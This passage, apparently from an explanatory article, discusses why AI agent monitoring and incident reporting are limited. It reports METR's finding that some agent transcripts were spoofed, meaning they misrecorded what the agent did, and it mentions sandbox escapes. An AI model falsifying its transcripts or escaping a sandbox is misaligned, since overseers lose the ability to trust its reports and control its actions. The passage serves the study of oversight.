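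Even a company that wanted to disclose everything might not know what had happened. According to noze, 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, meaning they did not faithfully record what the agent had done. Monitoring that relies on an agent's own transcript can therefore miss the behavior it is meant to detect. Records from a separate system that the agent cannot edit would be more reliable.

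Three cases are also too few to estimate how often any safeguard fails. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically, according to The Decoder. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would also need to count the attempts that a safeguard stopped, and a log of incidents leaves out those stopped before anyone noticed them. One known escape from a sandbox would mean a failure rate of 10% if there were ten attempts, but 0.01% if there were ten thousand.
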